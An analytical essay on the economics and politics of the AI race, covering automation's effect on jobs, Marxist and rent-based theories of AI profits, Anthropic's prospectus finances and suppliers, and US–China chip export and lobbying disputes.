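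Bargaining between the firms does not solve the problem. Three firms acting together would bear 9 of the 15 and would still automate. Four would bear 12 and would not automate, but each could then gain 7 per job by breaking the agreement. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas also argue that rivals cannot easily check how much a firm has automated.

The five-firm example requires fairly expensive AI. Workers cannot cut their spending by more than the wage they lose, so the wage must be at least 15. Automating saves only 10, so the AI must cost at least a third of the wage. If AI cost nothing, the firms would save the whole wage, which is at least as much as the demand they lose. In the paper's numerical example, AI costs 30% of the wage and the lost demand is only half the saving, so the firms gain from automating some jobs. But they automate too many. Each further job is harder to automate, and in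 a market with very many firms, they automate twice as many jobs as would maximise their joint profit.

The result also depends on displaced workers staying poorer. If they move to better-paid jobs, firms in the model automate too little. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas cite research showing that displaced workers have suffered large and lasting losses of income. In *Good Things Are Good*, a response to a different forecast of an AI-driven crash, Barro argues that cheaper services leave everyone else better off. Two married nurses who keep their jobs, for example, would pay less for insurance and travel and could spend the difference on other things. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas acknowledge that their measure of welfare misses some of the benefit from lower prices.

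John Ganz, in his newsletter Unpopular Front, reads the paper as Marx's theory of coercive competition in the language of conventional economics. He considers the problem of lost wages closer to Keynes than to Marx, and thinks a tax is too mild a remedy for it. He would prefer society to coordinate investment.

Ganz is right that both theories describe firms doing things that hurt them as a group, but they differ in how rivals' choices affect a firm's incentives. In Marx's example of the 12 articles, switching to the new method raises a producer's profit by 24 pence a day if he is the first and by 36 once everyone else has switched, so the pressure to switch grows as rivals do. In the basic version of *The AI Layoff Trap*, a firm gains 7 from automating whether or not its rivals automate, so their choices give it no additional reason to. The version in which AI produces more than the workers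 it replaces is closer to Marx, because a firm that doesn't automate loses customers.

The model does not include the AI labs and takes the price of AI as given. It explains why employers might keep buying AI even if they would all be better off buying less. The labs would earn money from the excess purchases, and a tax on automation would cut their sales. Anthropic's prospectus lists AI-specific taxes as a risk to its business, according to Hindustan Times.

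### Jobs and adoption so far

Some employers already say they are replacing people with AI. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas cite the payments company Block, which cut nearly half of its 10,000 staff in February 2026. Its chief executive, Jack Dorsey, said AI had made many of the jobs unnecessary and that most companies would reach the same conclusion within a year. The outplacement firm Challenger linked about 55,000 layoffs in 2025 to AI, according to another article in Fortune (2026).

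These explanations come from the employers, who may rather credit AI than admit they hired too many people. One reader of Ganz's essay compared these employers to retail chains that blamed shoplifters when they closed unprofitable shops. Bernie Sanders's Senate office reported in *The Big Tech Oligarchs War Against Workers* (2025) that Amazon has told its staff it expects AI to shrink its corporate workforce. The office also counted 27,000 layoffs at Amazon since 2022, but those cuts began before ChatGPT was released and can't all be due to AI.

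Payroll records are better evidence. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025), Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen of Stanford used data from the payroll company ADP to compare jobs that AI could affect a lot with jobs it could affect little. They found a 13% relative fall in employment among workers aged 22 to 25 in the most exposed jobs. The figure covers only those jobs, though news reports sometimes apply it to all young workers. Their August 2026 update, whose title begins "No Widespread Displacement", found that the gap had grown to 19%.

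Other researchers found little or no effect. In *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (2025), Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard linked surveys of Danish workers to official records and found almost no change in earnings or hours among people whose jobs were exposed to chatbots. Yale's Budget Lab reported in October 2025 that the mix of occupations in the United States was not changing unusually fast. Both studies predate the AI agents of 2026, which can carry out longer tasks. Neither rules out a fall confined to young workers in a few occupations, since such a small group has little effect on a national average.

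Critics of the Stanford study also point out that technology companies hired heavily during the pandemic and cut back when interest rates rose. The study compares workers within the same firm. This controls for shocks that affect all of a firm's workers equally, but it controls less well for a firm's decision to stop hiring junior programmers because it already has too many.

The pattern only partly fits Braverman's account. Junior staff mostly carry out work that others have planned, so their jobs should be at risk if AI takes over execution. But Braverman expected employers to replace expensive skilled workers with cheaper ones, and here the cheaper workers seem to be losing out first. Experienced staff may be next, or they may become more valuable because someone must set the tasks and check the results.

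Most employers have not joined an automation race yet. The share of American firms using AI rose from 18% to 22% in eight months, according to responses to the same Census Bureau question cited in the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis's *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* (2026). The figure counts firms rather than workers, and a firm can answer yes without replacing anyone. Four percentage points in eight months is fast growth, but a 22% share is hard to reconcile with the claim that competition already forces every company to automate.

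### Why programming came first

Labs automated programming before most other office work. Labour-process theory seems to explain this by programmers' high pay, while the technical explanation is that computers can check code. In reinforcement learning, something has to judge each of the model's attempts. If a lab can test a program for a tenth of a cent, checking a million attempts costs $1,000. If a lawyer at $300 an hour needs half an hour to judge a contract, checking a million attempts costs $150 million, and another lawyer might judge the contracts differently.

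Two cases help separate the explanations, and both favour the technical one. Senior managers are among the most expensive employees a company has, but their work is hard to check, and labs did not start with them. Labs have put a lot of effort into mathematics, where a computer can check a formal proof, even though mathematicians are few and their combined wages would be a tiny market.

Cabot Wealth reviewed the customer case studies in Anthropic's prospectus and found the results impressive in software, cybersecurity and life sciences but weak in other parts of the economy. Anthropic chose the case studies and had an incentive to pick good ones, so the weak results outside those fields also suggest that the rest of the $40 trillion is harder to reach.

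Translation fits neither explanation well. Translators are not especially well paid, and no program can fully check a translation. But models can learn from the enormous amount of translated text on the internet, and customers often accept a rough translation. Good training data and tolerance of mistakes can therefore matter as much as automatic checking.

A follower of Braverman could reply that managers helped to make code easy to check. Long before language models could program, software companies divided projects into small tasks and required automated tests, partly to supervise the work. This is partly right, although programmers also write tests to find their own mistakes. But ease of checking can't explain the scale of investment by itself, because chess is as easy to check as code and nobody expects a chess program to earn $40 trillion. It largely explains which jobs labs could automate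 first, while wages help explain why investors put so much money into the kinds of automation that worked.

### Labs that automate their own research

Labs also use their coding tools to build the next model. Mowshowitz reports that Anthropic's prospectus calls this "closing the loop". Anthropic says that Claude wrote over 80% of the code it merged into its systems in May 2026. It also says that Claude led 26% of its AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February, though it used its own models to rate who had led the work. The code figure is weak evidence of how much faster the research went, since writing code is only part of research.

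In November 2026, METR, a research organisation outside Anthropic, estimated that the company's models were improving almost twice as fast on certain tests as they had a year earlier. Larger training runs could not explain the faster pace, and METR attributed it to AI's help in improving the models, according to The Business Times' *The end might be nigh. Here, have some Anthropic shares* (2026). But better data, more staff or more computing power for experiments could also explain it.

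Saving wages is an unlikely motive here. Mowshowitz gives Anthropic's headcount as about 5,300. Even if each employee cost $2 million a year, a deliberately high figure, six months of pay would come to $5.3 billion. Anthropic spent almost $9 billion on computing and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, according to Mint's *The biggest takeaways from Anthropic’s IPO prospectus*. A lab that replaced its whole staff would still have most of its costs, and it would gain far more from getting its next model a few months earlier.

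The coordination account therefore explains this case better than Judge's wage-bill argument. A lab that expects its rivals to automate research has to do the same or fall behind, and a lab funded by donations would face the same pressure. Selling AI still matters, because the coding tools that speed up a lab's research also bring in revenue, which helps pay for the next model.

Labour-process theory adds a motive that the race models leave out, control over researchers. Few people know how to train a frontier model, and they can leave and start a rival, as Anthropic's founders did. When OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023, more than 700 of the company's roughly 770 employees threatened to quit, and he returned within days. If a company's own models did most of its research, its managers would have less to fear from such a threat, including one from researchers who objected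 to an unsafe release. No public document shows that managers automate research for this reason, but automation would weaken one of the few checks on a lab that are not controlled by its rivals or investors.

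## Whether the prize is monopoly rent

Investors valued Anthropic at $1.5 trillion in November 2026, although it had made an operating loss the quarter before. Several left-wing theorists would say these investors were bidding for rent, the income from controlling something others need. On this view, a lab races to reach a position where it no longer has to compete. However, a company other than a lab may end up collecting the rent.

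### Four theories of rent

Critics of technology companies often conflate four theories of rent. The theories differ over how a company comes to control an asset and what it can then do. For Larch, the invented billing company, the asset was an archive of billing codes, and it charged competitors $1 million a year for access.

Nick Srnicek's *Platform Capitalism* (2016) starts from data and network effects. A product has network effects if it becomes more useful as more people use it. Drivers join Uber because passengers use it, and passengers use it because drivers have joined. Similarly, hospitals would use Larch's codes because insurers already did. More users also produce more data, which helps the company improve its service and stay ahead of competitors.

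In *Capitalism, Power and Innovation* (2021), the economist Cecilia Rikap uses the term "intellectual monopolies" for large companies that do research with universities and start-ups but keep the results as patents, data or secrets. She and Bengt-Åke Lundvall found that Google, Amazon and Microsoft wrote many scientific papers with outsiders but shared ownership of very few patents. On this theory, Larch would have built its archive from corrections that hospital clerks sent in for free.

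Brett Christophers treats digital technology as only one source of rent among several. His *Rentier Capitalism* (2020), a study of Britain, defines rent as income from controlling a scarce asset where there is little or no competition. Land, oil fields, patents and power lines all qualify as such assets. By this definition, Larch could earn rent from its archive even if it had bought the archive from someone else and never improved it.

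Techno-feudalism is the boldest of the four. Cédric Durand's *Technoféodalisme* (2020) compares people and businesses that cannot do without digital services to serfs who could not leave the land. Yanis Varoufakis argues in *Technofeudalism* (2023) that rent has replaced profit as the main source of economic power. He says Amazon's website is not really a market, because Amazon's software decides which buyers see which sellers. In his terms, Larch would be a lord if it could decide which of its competitors did business with hospitals.

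### Morozov's objection

"Critique of Techno-Feudal Reason" (*New Left Review*, 2022), by the technology writer Evgeny Morozov, argues that techno-feudal theorists define capitalism too narrowly, as competition between firms that profit by employing workers. That definition makes monopoly, state help and taking things without paying look like a return to feudalism, although capitalists, he says, have always relied on them. Morozov also denies that Google is an idle landlord, because it spends heavily on staff, machines and research to produce search results, with other people's web pages as free raw material.

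Durand answered in the same journal that a company can invest heavily and still live off other people's dependence, if it invests to control what they need. Varoufakis defends his position by arguing that, although capitalism always contained rent, profit used to be the stronger force.

The two sides expect different behaviour. A landlord whose tenants cannot leave has little reason to keep building, whereas Marx's producer keeps his extra profit only until others copy him, so he has to keep investing. The cloud companies' capital expenditure now exceeds their operating cash flow, which favours Morozov. Durand's reply can explain that spending too, but only in a way that stops investment from counting as evidence for either side. His theory would be easier to test if it predicted that the spending will fall once customers cannot leave.

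### What the theories predict for AI

Most of these books came out before ChatGPT, so the predictions below are inferences from their arguments.

| | Where rent should collect | What should happen once someone has won |
|---|---|---|
| Platform capitalism | The chatbot or marketplace with the most users | The race for users ends, and the winner enters neighbouring markets |
| Intellectual monopoly | Companies that coordinate other people's research, mainly the cloud giants | Racing continues, because knowledge goes out of date |
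| Rentier capitalism | Owners of the scarcest asset, such as chips or electricity | Owners protect the asset and invest less |
| Techno-feudalism | Cloud companies that businesses cannot leave | Fees and political power replace competition on price |

### AI models

No lab has kept the best model for long. The lead on Epoch AI's capability index changed hands 17 times between February 2024 and June 2026, or about once every seven weeks. Some of those changes may be noise, since the scores are uncertain by several points, but the lead would not change this often if one lab had a secure monopoly.

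Prices have also fallen steeply. Stanford's *AI Index Report 2025* tracks the price of matching GPT-3.5, the model behind the first ChatGPT, on a general knowledge test. The cheapest model that could do so cost $20 per million tokens in November 2022 and 7 cents in October 2024.

Falling prices do not necessarily hurt a lab's margins, because its costs fall too. Anthropic says Opus 5.5 cut the cost of a task by about 40% compared with Opus 5, through a lower price and better efficiency, "while preserving our margins." According to Tom's Hardware, Anthropic kept 85 cents of each dollar of revenue in the first half of 2026 after paying to serve its customers, up from 12 cents a year earlier.

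Those 85 cents also have to cover the cost of developing the models, so they are not necessarily rent. A drug company can likewise sell pills for far more than they cost to make and still lose money if its research was expensive. Anthropic had an operating loss over the same six months, so it was not yet collecting monopoly rent on its business as a whole.

Market share is more concentrated than the lead changes suggest. Pejic reports that Anthropic receives 55% of what businesses spend on API access (connecting their own software to a lab's models), nearly double OpenAI's share. The figure comes from Menlo Ventures, an investor in Anthropic, and leaves out much of the AI that Google bundles with its other products. In Menlo's earlier surveys, OpenAI, the early leader, fell from a 50% share in 2023 to 25% by mid-2025, which would be surprising if network effects were strong.

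Network effects should be weak for chatbots, because a chatbot does not become much more useful to one person when another person uses it. The labs do learn from their users' conversations, but that advantage did not stop OpenAI from losing market share.

Knowledge also leaks out of the labs. Vincent, Prewitt and Li (2025) argue in *Collective Bargaining in the Information Economy Can Address AI-Driven Power Concentration* that competition pushes the price of information towards zero because copying it costs almost nothing, and that the gains go to whoever has the means to gather and process it. Labs train on other people's writing at almost no cost for the content, but other labs then train on the leading models' output. Google published the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, in 2017, and OpenAI and Anthropic built their businesses on it. Here start-ups captured a giant's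 knowledge, the reverse of what Rikap describes, though Google now earns money from Anthropic as a supplier and shareholder.

### Where a dollar of revenue goes

Anthropic's prospectus makes it possible to trace the money that goes to the companies that supply and distribute its models. The table combines Tom's Hardware's estimates of how Anthropic divided its computing with the fees reported in Hindustan Times' *Anthropic grows more reliant on Google, Amazon, Microsoft* (2026).

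| First half of 2026 | Cents per dollar of revenue |
|---|---|
| Computing for training, research and internal use | at least 36.4 |
| Computing for paying customers | at most 14.6 |
| Computing for free users | at most 3.9 |
| Fees to channel partners, including cloud companies | at least 16.6 |
| Everything else, including wages | at most 32.7 |
| Total costs | about 104 |

Computing took 55 cents of each dollar, and Anthropic lost about 4 cents.

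The split also depends on what counts as revenue. When a customer buys Claude through Amazon, Anthropic counts the full price as revenue and Amazon's cut as a marketing cost. OpenAI has told investors that this inflates Anthropic's revenue by billions of dollars, while Anthropic says it is following accounting rules (龙, 2026, *Anthropic 2万亿美元IPO自揭软肋*). If one subtracts the fees from revenue, 66 cents of each remaining dollar goes to computing.

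Amazon and Google kept about 16 cents of each dollar of Anthropic sales they handled in 2025. Their share may have risen since. In the first half of 2026, the cloud companies handled about $7.8 billion of sales, and fees to channel partners were $2.7 billion higher than a year earlier. If the cloud companies received the whole increase, they kept around 35 cents per dollar. If they still charged 16 cents, other partners must have received more than half of the increase. A doubled fee would be good evidence for the techno-feudal view, but the published totals do not show who received the money.

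OpenAI has depended even more heavily on one supplier. According to leaked accounts described by capefearadvisors, it had $13.07 billion in revenue and $34 billion in costs in 2025, and it paid Microsoft close to half of those costs, which was more than its total revenue.

### Chips and cloud computing

A payment to a supplier is not all rent, because suppliers have costs. Nvidia is the clearest case of a supplier that keeps much of what it receives. In the year to January 2026, $194 billion of its $216 billion revenue came from data centres. It kept 71% of its total revenue after the cost of making its products (its gross margin), and about 60% after also paying for research and other running costs.

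Suppose a cloud company receives 55 cents from a lab. It spends 25 cents on Nvidia's chips and 20 on buildings, electricity and staff, and keeps 10. At a 71% gross margin, Nvidia keeps about 18 of its 25 cents. Together, the two suppliers keep about 28 of the 55 cents as margin. Part of that margin pays for chip research, and part is the ordinary return any investor would want, so the monopoly rent is less than 28 cents.

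Nvidia's margin could be a reward for better products, like the extra profit earned by Marx's first producer to double his output. If so, it should shrink once rivals have had time to copy those products. Anthropic already uses chips from Amazon, Google and AMD as well as Nvidia, and its largest orders are for chips designed by Google. Nvidia has kept its margins high despite these rivals, partly because many developers write software for its chips, but it does not control any input that every lab must buy from it.

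Scarcity is easier to see in Anthropic's third quarter, when the company spent $5 billion on computing under short-term contracts. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) quotes the company telling investors that this computing cost "significantly more than comparable compute" under long-term contracts. Anthropic does not give the difference. If short-term computing cost 50% more, about $1.7 billion of the bill was a premium for getting it quickly, or 10 cents for each dollar of revenue that quarter.

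Labs can collect this kind of rent too. Anthropic's revenue per dollar of computing rose from $0.40 in early 2025 to $2.08 in the second quarter of 2026, which it linked to having bought capacity 12–18 months ahead. That capacity was scarce once customers wanted more than Anthropic could supply. In the third quarter, when it had to buy more at short notice, the figure fell to about $1.71. Christophers's theory fits both periods, since the gain went to whoever already had the computing power.

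Under a strict version of the theory, TSMC would have the largest margins, because it makes all four companies' chips and, according to Hindustan Times, has sometimes been unable to meet demand. Its gross margin in 2025 was about 60%, below Nvidia's. The comparison is rough because TSMC's costs include its factories, but scarcity alone evidently does not determine who gets the money, and bargaining power and product design also matter.

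### Landlords that own part of their tenant

Toscano notes in *In These Times* that industry commentators call the companies that control AI hardware "compute landlords". Like landlords, these companies benefit from long contracts that are hard to leave. Anthropic told investors that moving its work to other providers would be "costly" and "time-consuming", and could make its computing less efficient. Anthropic's own customers, by contrast, can leave at any time, as Kahn (2026) points out in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*.

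Amazon's largest gain from Anthropic so far has come from owning shares. According to New York Times figures cited by Toscano, Amazon's $18 billion investment was worth more than $250 billion after the listing, and Google's $33 billion investment was worth more than $140 billion. Amazon's paper gain of at least $232 billion is more than twice the minimum Anthropic has agreed to pay it for computing over ten years, and most of that payment will cover Amazon's costs.

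Amazon's gains on its Anthropic stake reflect the market's estimate of profits that Anthropic has yet to earn. They are therefore not rent, and Amazon could lose them if the share price fell. They also complicate the idea that suppliers take all the money. If shareholders expected suppliers to keep taking Anthropic's profits, its shares would be worth very little, so they evidently expect the lab to keep a good deal.

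That expectation requires enormous sales. Understanding AI's *Anthropic's financials are surprisingly strong* (2026) calculates that Anthropic needs hundreds of billions of dollars in annual revenue to recoup its computing spending. PitchBook (2026) estimated that even the earlier $965 billion valuation assumed revenue of $345–450 billion in 2030, at least five times the third-quarter pace.

The prize does not require a monopoly. Anthropic's adjusted operating margin, which leaves out some costs, was 15% in the third quarter, according to The Tribune's *Anthropic revenue surges 1,127% to USD 17 billion in Q3* (2026). At that margin, annual revenue of $400 billion would produce $60 billion in adjusted operating profit. At 25 times earnings, a company that profitable could be worth $1.5 trillion. If the market is big enough, several competing labs could each earn that much.

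### Why labs race if suppliers collect the money

Suppliers already make large profits from AI, while the labs that race hardest mostly make losses. One possible explanation is the economist Gordon Tullock's model of a contest for rent. Suppose three labs compete for a monopoly worth $900 billion, and each one's chance of winning equals its share of the total spending. In equilibrium, each spends $200 billion and expects to gain $100 billion after subtracting its spending. If one lab alone changed its spending, its expected gain would fall to about $95 billion if it spent $150 billion, or about $96 billion if it spent $250 billion.

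The three labs together spend $600 billion, two-thirds of what the monopoly is worth, before anyone has won it. If they spend it on computing, suppliers receive $600 billion whoever wins. With ten labs the total would be $810 billion, and a lab with no rivals would not need to spend anything. Suppliers can therefore profit from a race for a monopoly they do not expect to own. How much of the revenue they keep as profit depends on how scarce their products are.

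Anthropic's accounts fit this explanation, since most of its computing goes to research and internal work. But research spending also makes sense for a lab that only wants its next model to sell. Distinguishing the two explanations requires knowing whether a lead today could become a lasting one.

Switching costs are the most common way for a lab to charge more than an equally good rival. Suppose a customer pays a lab $100,000 a year, and moving to the rival would cost $30,000 once. If the customer plans three years ahead, the lab can charge about $10,000 a year more than the rival without losing the customer. Labs that expect this may offer up to $30,000 in discounts to sign the customer first. Switching costs therefore intensify the race while customers are still choosing a lab and weaken it afterwards.

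Many large customers chose their AI supplier recently. Anthropic had more than 11,900 customers worth at least $100,000 a year in September 2026, up from about 950 a year earlier. More than half of them used both its developer platform and at least one of its applications, compared with around 30% at the end of 2025, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1* (2026). A business that uses several products from one supplier has more to replace if it leaves.

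Anthropic also reports net revenue retention of about 900%, which means that customers now spend roughly $900 for every $100 they spent a year earlier. This shows rapid growth in use, but heavy users can still be free to leave. Better evidence of lock-in would be customers who stayed after a price rise while an equally good rival charged less.

ITPro's *What enterprises can learn from Anthropic's IPO prospectus about vendor dependency* (2026) cites a survey of 500 American executives, 47% of whom said their business would stop working properly if its main AI supplier shut off service. Zapier, the automation company that ran the survey, benefits if businesses worry about this. An actual interruption in the summer of 2026 had more mixed effects. Anthropic had to block foreign nationals from its top models and could comply in time only by switching the models off for everyone. Jan Karstens,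 an executive at the software company Avantra, told ITPro that teams with a backup plan barely noticed, while the others had to scramble. Coding agents could make such plans cheaper by rewriting the software that connects a business to its supplier.

Self-improving AI could create a more lasting lead. Anthropic warned investors in November that it might "imminently" meet its own definition of "dramatically accelerated progress attributable to AI", according to Rijo. Suppose a leading lab gains 1 point a month on some measure of ability, and a follower 4 points behind gains 1.2, because copying is easier than inventing. The follower catches up in 20 months. But if AI speeds up the leader's research by half, the leader gains 1.5 points a month and its lead grows.

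But if the follower's slightly older models also speed up its research by half, it gains 1.8 points a month and catches up in about 13 months. A lead lasts only if the newest AI is much better at research than AI from a few months ago, or if the leader keeps its best model to itself and gives up the sales.

If a lead did last, the winner would control more than most monopolists. In *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, the economist Carvalho (2025) argues that a few firms could control "a large part of the world's cognitive labor force," because AI can do many kinds of mental work and a company can sell it worldwide. These firms could hurt a company or a whole country by refusing it access. Carvalho presents this as an extreme risk, not a forecast, and says it depends on how easily others can catch up with the best models.

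### A permanent prize or a temporary lead

In race models such as Armstrong and colleagues', one winner takes the whole prize and the race ends. The evidence on AI models so far looks more like a series of short leads, with suppliers paid throughout. How much a lab expects to lose by pausing depends heavily on which of these patterns it thinks will hold in future.

Suppose a permanent monopoly is worth $900 billion, and a two-month pause would lower a lab's chance of winning it from a third to a quarter. The pause would cost the lab $75 billion in expected value. If instead no lead can last, and having the best model earns an extra $1 billion a month, the same pause would cost at most $2 billion. Labs may race as if the prize were permanent even when past leads were brief, because a small chance of a lasting monopoly can be worth more than all the short leads combined.

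Some critics think the leading labs would rather share the prize than fight for it. Toscano quotes the journalist Steve Howell, who describes Amodei's call for a slower pace as an attempt "to form a cartel with the other major players". A limit on speed that also kept out new competitors would protect the leaders' profits, but that alone does not show what Amodei's motive is. The details of any agreement would be better evidence, especially whether new labs could join on the same terms and whether members agreed on prices as well as safety.

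If the hope of monopoly rent drives the race, governments could weaken it by making a monopoly harder to keep. They could require labs to let customers move their data and software easily, or stop cloud companies from favouring their own models. Vincent and colleagues want writers, researchers and other producers of information to bargain collectively with AI companies, which would leave the winner with less of the gain. A smaller prize made the race safer in Gan's model. None of these measures would help much against a lab that wanted to be first for reasons other than money. Lower profits could also leave labs with less to spend on safety.

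## Using rivalry with China to win state support

Governments could reduce the rewards of winning the AI race, but the American government has more often helped companies pursue them. Companies often cite the rivalry with China when they ask for this help. The AI Now Institute thinks they use the rivalry to get what they want from the state, while some Marxists think states and companies are taking part in the same contest.

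### "AI Arms Race 2.0"

According to the AI Now Institute, representatives of the technology industry have talked of an AI arms race with China since the mid-2010s, at first mainly to resist regulation. They used the idea to oppose a federal data protection law, a package of antitrust reforms in 2022 and a bill on AI accountability. The institute uses the term "AI arms race 2.0" for the period from about 2023, when the government began to promote the leading companies through direct investment, subsidies and export controls (limits on what companies may sell abroad), in addition to deregulation.

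A company that persuades officials that its progress is a matter of national security can ask for public money, land and electricity on those grounds, and can argue that any new rule would help China. If the country's defence seems to depend on the company, the government may feel obliged to rescue it from bankruptcy. OpenAI has told the government that a broad right to train on copyrighted material is a security matter, and has threatened to relocate if it does not get enough support. In March 2025 it offered to cooperate with the government in return for lighter regulation, according to Exame's *OpenAI, Anthropic e Nvidia batem recordes de gastos com lobby nos EUA* (2026).

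Labs have also opened their products to the armed forces. OpenAI dropped its ban on military use in January 2024, and Google dropped its ban on weapons a year later. In July 2025, the Pentagon awarded Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each. That is little money for a frontier lab, about 1% of Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026. Lighter regulation and faster access to electricity are probably worth far more to the labs.

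Contracts matter more to companies that specialise in defence. The Pentagon's request for AI funding grew from about $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024, according to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*. Palantir, which sells software to armed forces, and Scale AI, which prepares training data, had both cited China when pushing for more money. But the defence secretary, Mark Esper, had already cited China in 2019 when he asked technology companies to work with the military.

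The institute has good evidence of what companies asked for but weaker evidence of why they got it. It acknowledges that the policy began under Joe Biden, whose officials had their own views about economic security, and that Donald Trump expanded it.

### The Marxist alternative

In her article for the journal *International Socialism*, Alexander describes a "fusion of inter-state with inter-capitalist competition". Companies need governments for electricity, foreign markets and orders, while governments need companies for weapons and economic growth. The American state therefore loses some power when an American company loses ground to a Chinese one.

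Two days after DeepSeek published its R1 model in January 2025, Scale AI's chief executive, Alexandr Wang, released a letter telling Trump how to "win the AI war". He wanted the government to spend more and, like the industry, to put more of the money into computing power. That March, the drone manufacturer Adam Bry told an investment conference that the military should spend billions of dollars on small drones, about as much as consumers did. Bry also said the only thing worse than both sides having nuclear weapons was for only the adversary to have them. This is the reasoning of the prisoner's dilemma, and it doesn't depend on anyone making money from drones.

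Alexander and the AI Now Institute disagree about how much of the US government's interest in an AI race comes from companies. If companies persuaded the government that it was in a race, its interest might fade once they stopped lobbying. On Alexander's account, that interest would continue because the government's power depends on its industries. She thinks the government neither simply obeys companies nor simply commands them, and says it still has to negotiate with the largest.

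Her theory is harder to test because almost any American policy would fit it, whether the government helped a company or overruled it for the sake of other companies. The nuclear arms race is a possible counterexample, because the Soviet Union had no private arms companies. Some Marxists reply that the Soviet Union was state capitalist, but if every state that races counts as capitalist, no arms race could disprove the theory.

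### Toscano's "racket"

Toscano, writing in *In These Times*, compares the AI industry to a racketeer, which the sociologist Charles Tilly defines as someone who creates a threat and then charges people for protection from it. AI companies warn that their technology could cause human extinction but keep building it. In Toscano's view, the public is supposed to accept American imperialism as the protection. Noema's *The Politics Of Superintelligence* similarly argues that such warnings make AI companies seem indispensable, in a role that requires enormous investment and little regulation.

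Tilly contrasted the racketeer with a legitimate protector, who has little control over whether the danger appears. Whether Toscano's label fits therefore depends on what Chinese labs would do if American labs stopped. An American lab is closer to a protector if Chinese labs would build equally dangerous systems anyway, and closer to a racketeer if they mostly copy American labs. DeepSeek's first strong reasoning model came four months after OpenAI's, which suggests some copying, but nobody knows how long DeepSeek would have taken without OpenAI's example.

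The comparison to a protection racket fits the labs' appeals to governments better than their ordinary business. Unlike a shopkeeper who pays a racketeer to be left alone, most of Anthropic's customers pay for software that does useful work. "Racket" also implies bad faith, but an executive who sincerely feared both AI and China could behave the same way.

### Nvidia and Anthropic on chip exports

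Chip exports are a better test because two companies that both appeal to the national interest want opposite policies. In 2025, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for controls on chip exports to China, and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, publicly rebuked him, according to Big Technology (2025). Amodei has warned that authoritarian governments could use AI to dominate others militarily. Huang argues that controls encourage China to make its own chips and that sales keep foreign developers using American technology.

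Each position fits the company's interest in selling chips. Alexander says China is Nvidia's second-largest market, after the United States. HeadTopics' *Nvidia Reinstates Huang as CEO as Open-Weight AI and Chip Export* reports that the American government approved shipments of nearly 900,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese companies from December 2025 to May 2026. At a hypothetical $25,000 each, these chips would bring in $22.5 billion, about a tenth of Nvidia's revenue in the year to January 2026.

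Anthropic buys chips and sells models, so it loses no chip sales to export controls. The controls also make it harder for Chinese labs to compete and may leave more chips for American buyers. Both companies took positions that could have been guessed from what they sell.

But Anthropic would also support export controls if it were sincerely concerned about security, so its support doesn't show whether its motives are commercial or sincere. Many people with no stake in a lab want controls too. National security experts were angry when Trump let Nvidia resume sales of its H20 chip to China in 2025, according to Phenomenal World's *Great Power Antinomies* (2025). Someone who wanted American labs to slow down, as Amodei later did, would also want a longer lead over China, because it would give the labs more time.

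Decisions that cost Anthropic money are more informative. In September 2025 it stopped selling to companies under majority Chinese ownership, and an executive told the Financial Times that this would cost it revenue in the low hundreds of millions of dollars. That was perhaps a few per cent of its annualised revenue, which was then just over $5 billion. The ban also benefited Anthropic by making it harder for Chinese labs to train on Claude's answers.

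In July 2025, Wired published a memo in which Amodei told staff that Anthropic would seek investment from the Gulf states, although this would probably enrich dictators. He wrote that staying at the frontier would be much harder without the money. Qatar's sovereign fund joined Anthropic's funding round that September. Anthropic seems to have been willing to lose some customers over Amodei's worry about authoritarian governments, but not to refuse capital.

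The dispute over chips also counts against Toscano's claim that the big technology companies are interlocked in their political strategies as well as their finances. Nvidia agreed in November 2025 to invest in Anthropic, but the two companies continued to disagree about exports.

Nor has either company consistently got its way. The table uses the history in HeadTopics.

| | American decision | Effect on Nvidia's possible sales |
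|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | Restricts exports of advanced chips to China | Lower |
| 2023 | Covers chips designed to fall just below the limits | Lower |
| January 2025 | Announces a worldwide licence requirement | Lower, once in force |
| May 2025 | Declines to enforce that requirement | Higher |
| Late 2025 | Allows sales of the H200, a more advanced chip, to China | Higher |
| November 2026 | Requires licences for five more countries, to stop smuggling | Lower |

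The World Socialist Web Site's *Anthropic’s record IPO* (2026) argues from a Marxist perspective that American finance had sided with Anthropic. Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang had resigned on November 12 after news reports about his private life raised security questions, and the article describes a political operation to remove the leading corporate opponent of separating the American and Chinese economies. Huang's return soon weakened this interpretation. According to NPR's *Nvidia's board of directors brings Jensen Huang back as CEO* (2026), the board reinstated him on November 23, citing advice from senior officials that he posed no security risk, and Trump called his leadership necessary for the American economy. The same administration had tightened the export rules the week before.

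### Lobbying, elections and the White House accord

OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia together spent about $7.5 million on federal lobbying in the third quarter of 2026, 61% more than a year earlier, according to POGO's *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026). The amounts in their filings add up to $5.8 million. Infobae's *OpenAI, Anthropic y Nvidia gastaron USD 7,5 millones en lobby en Washington* (2026) attributes the difference to accounting methods. Anthropic spent $2.1 million, about 12 cents for every $1,000 of its revenue. Lobbying costs these companies so little that even a small chance of a favourable rule could justify it.

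UA.News' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia set US lobbying spending records* (2026) reports that Anthropic and Nvidia both lobbied on export controls. But much of the companies' lobbying had no obvious connection with China. Anthropic also lobbied on children's online safety and the cost of electricity for data centres, and OpenAI lobbied on copyright and safety oversight. Exame points out that the filings do not show which side a company took or whether it succeeded.

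Election spending shows the companies' disagreements more clearly. Public First, which Anthropic and Amodei helped fund, spent more than $63 million in the 2026 midterms on candidates who wanted stricter regulation, according to NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* (2026). Ten of its 17 congressional candidates won. Its rival, Leading the Future, spent at least $54 million in favour of lighter federal rules, and 41 of its 48 candidates won, many of them in safe seats. Leading the Future's backers include the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, according to UA.News' *AI groups spent $15 million on US congressional elections*.

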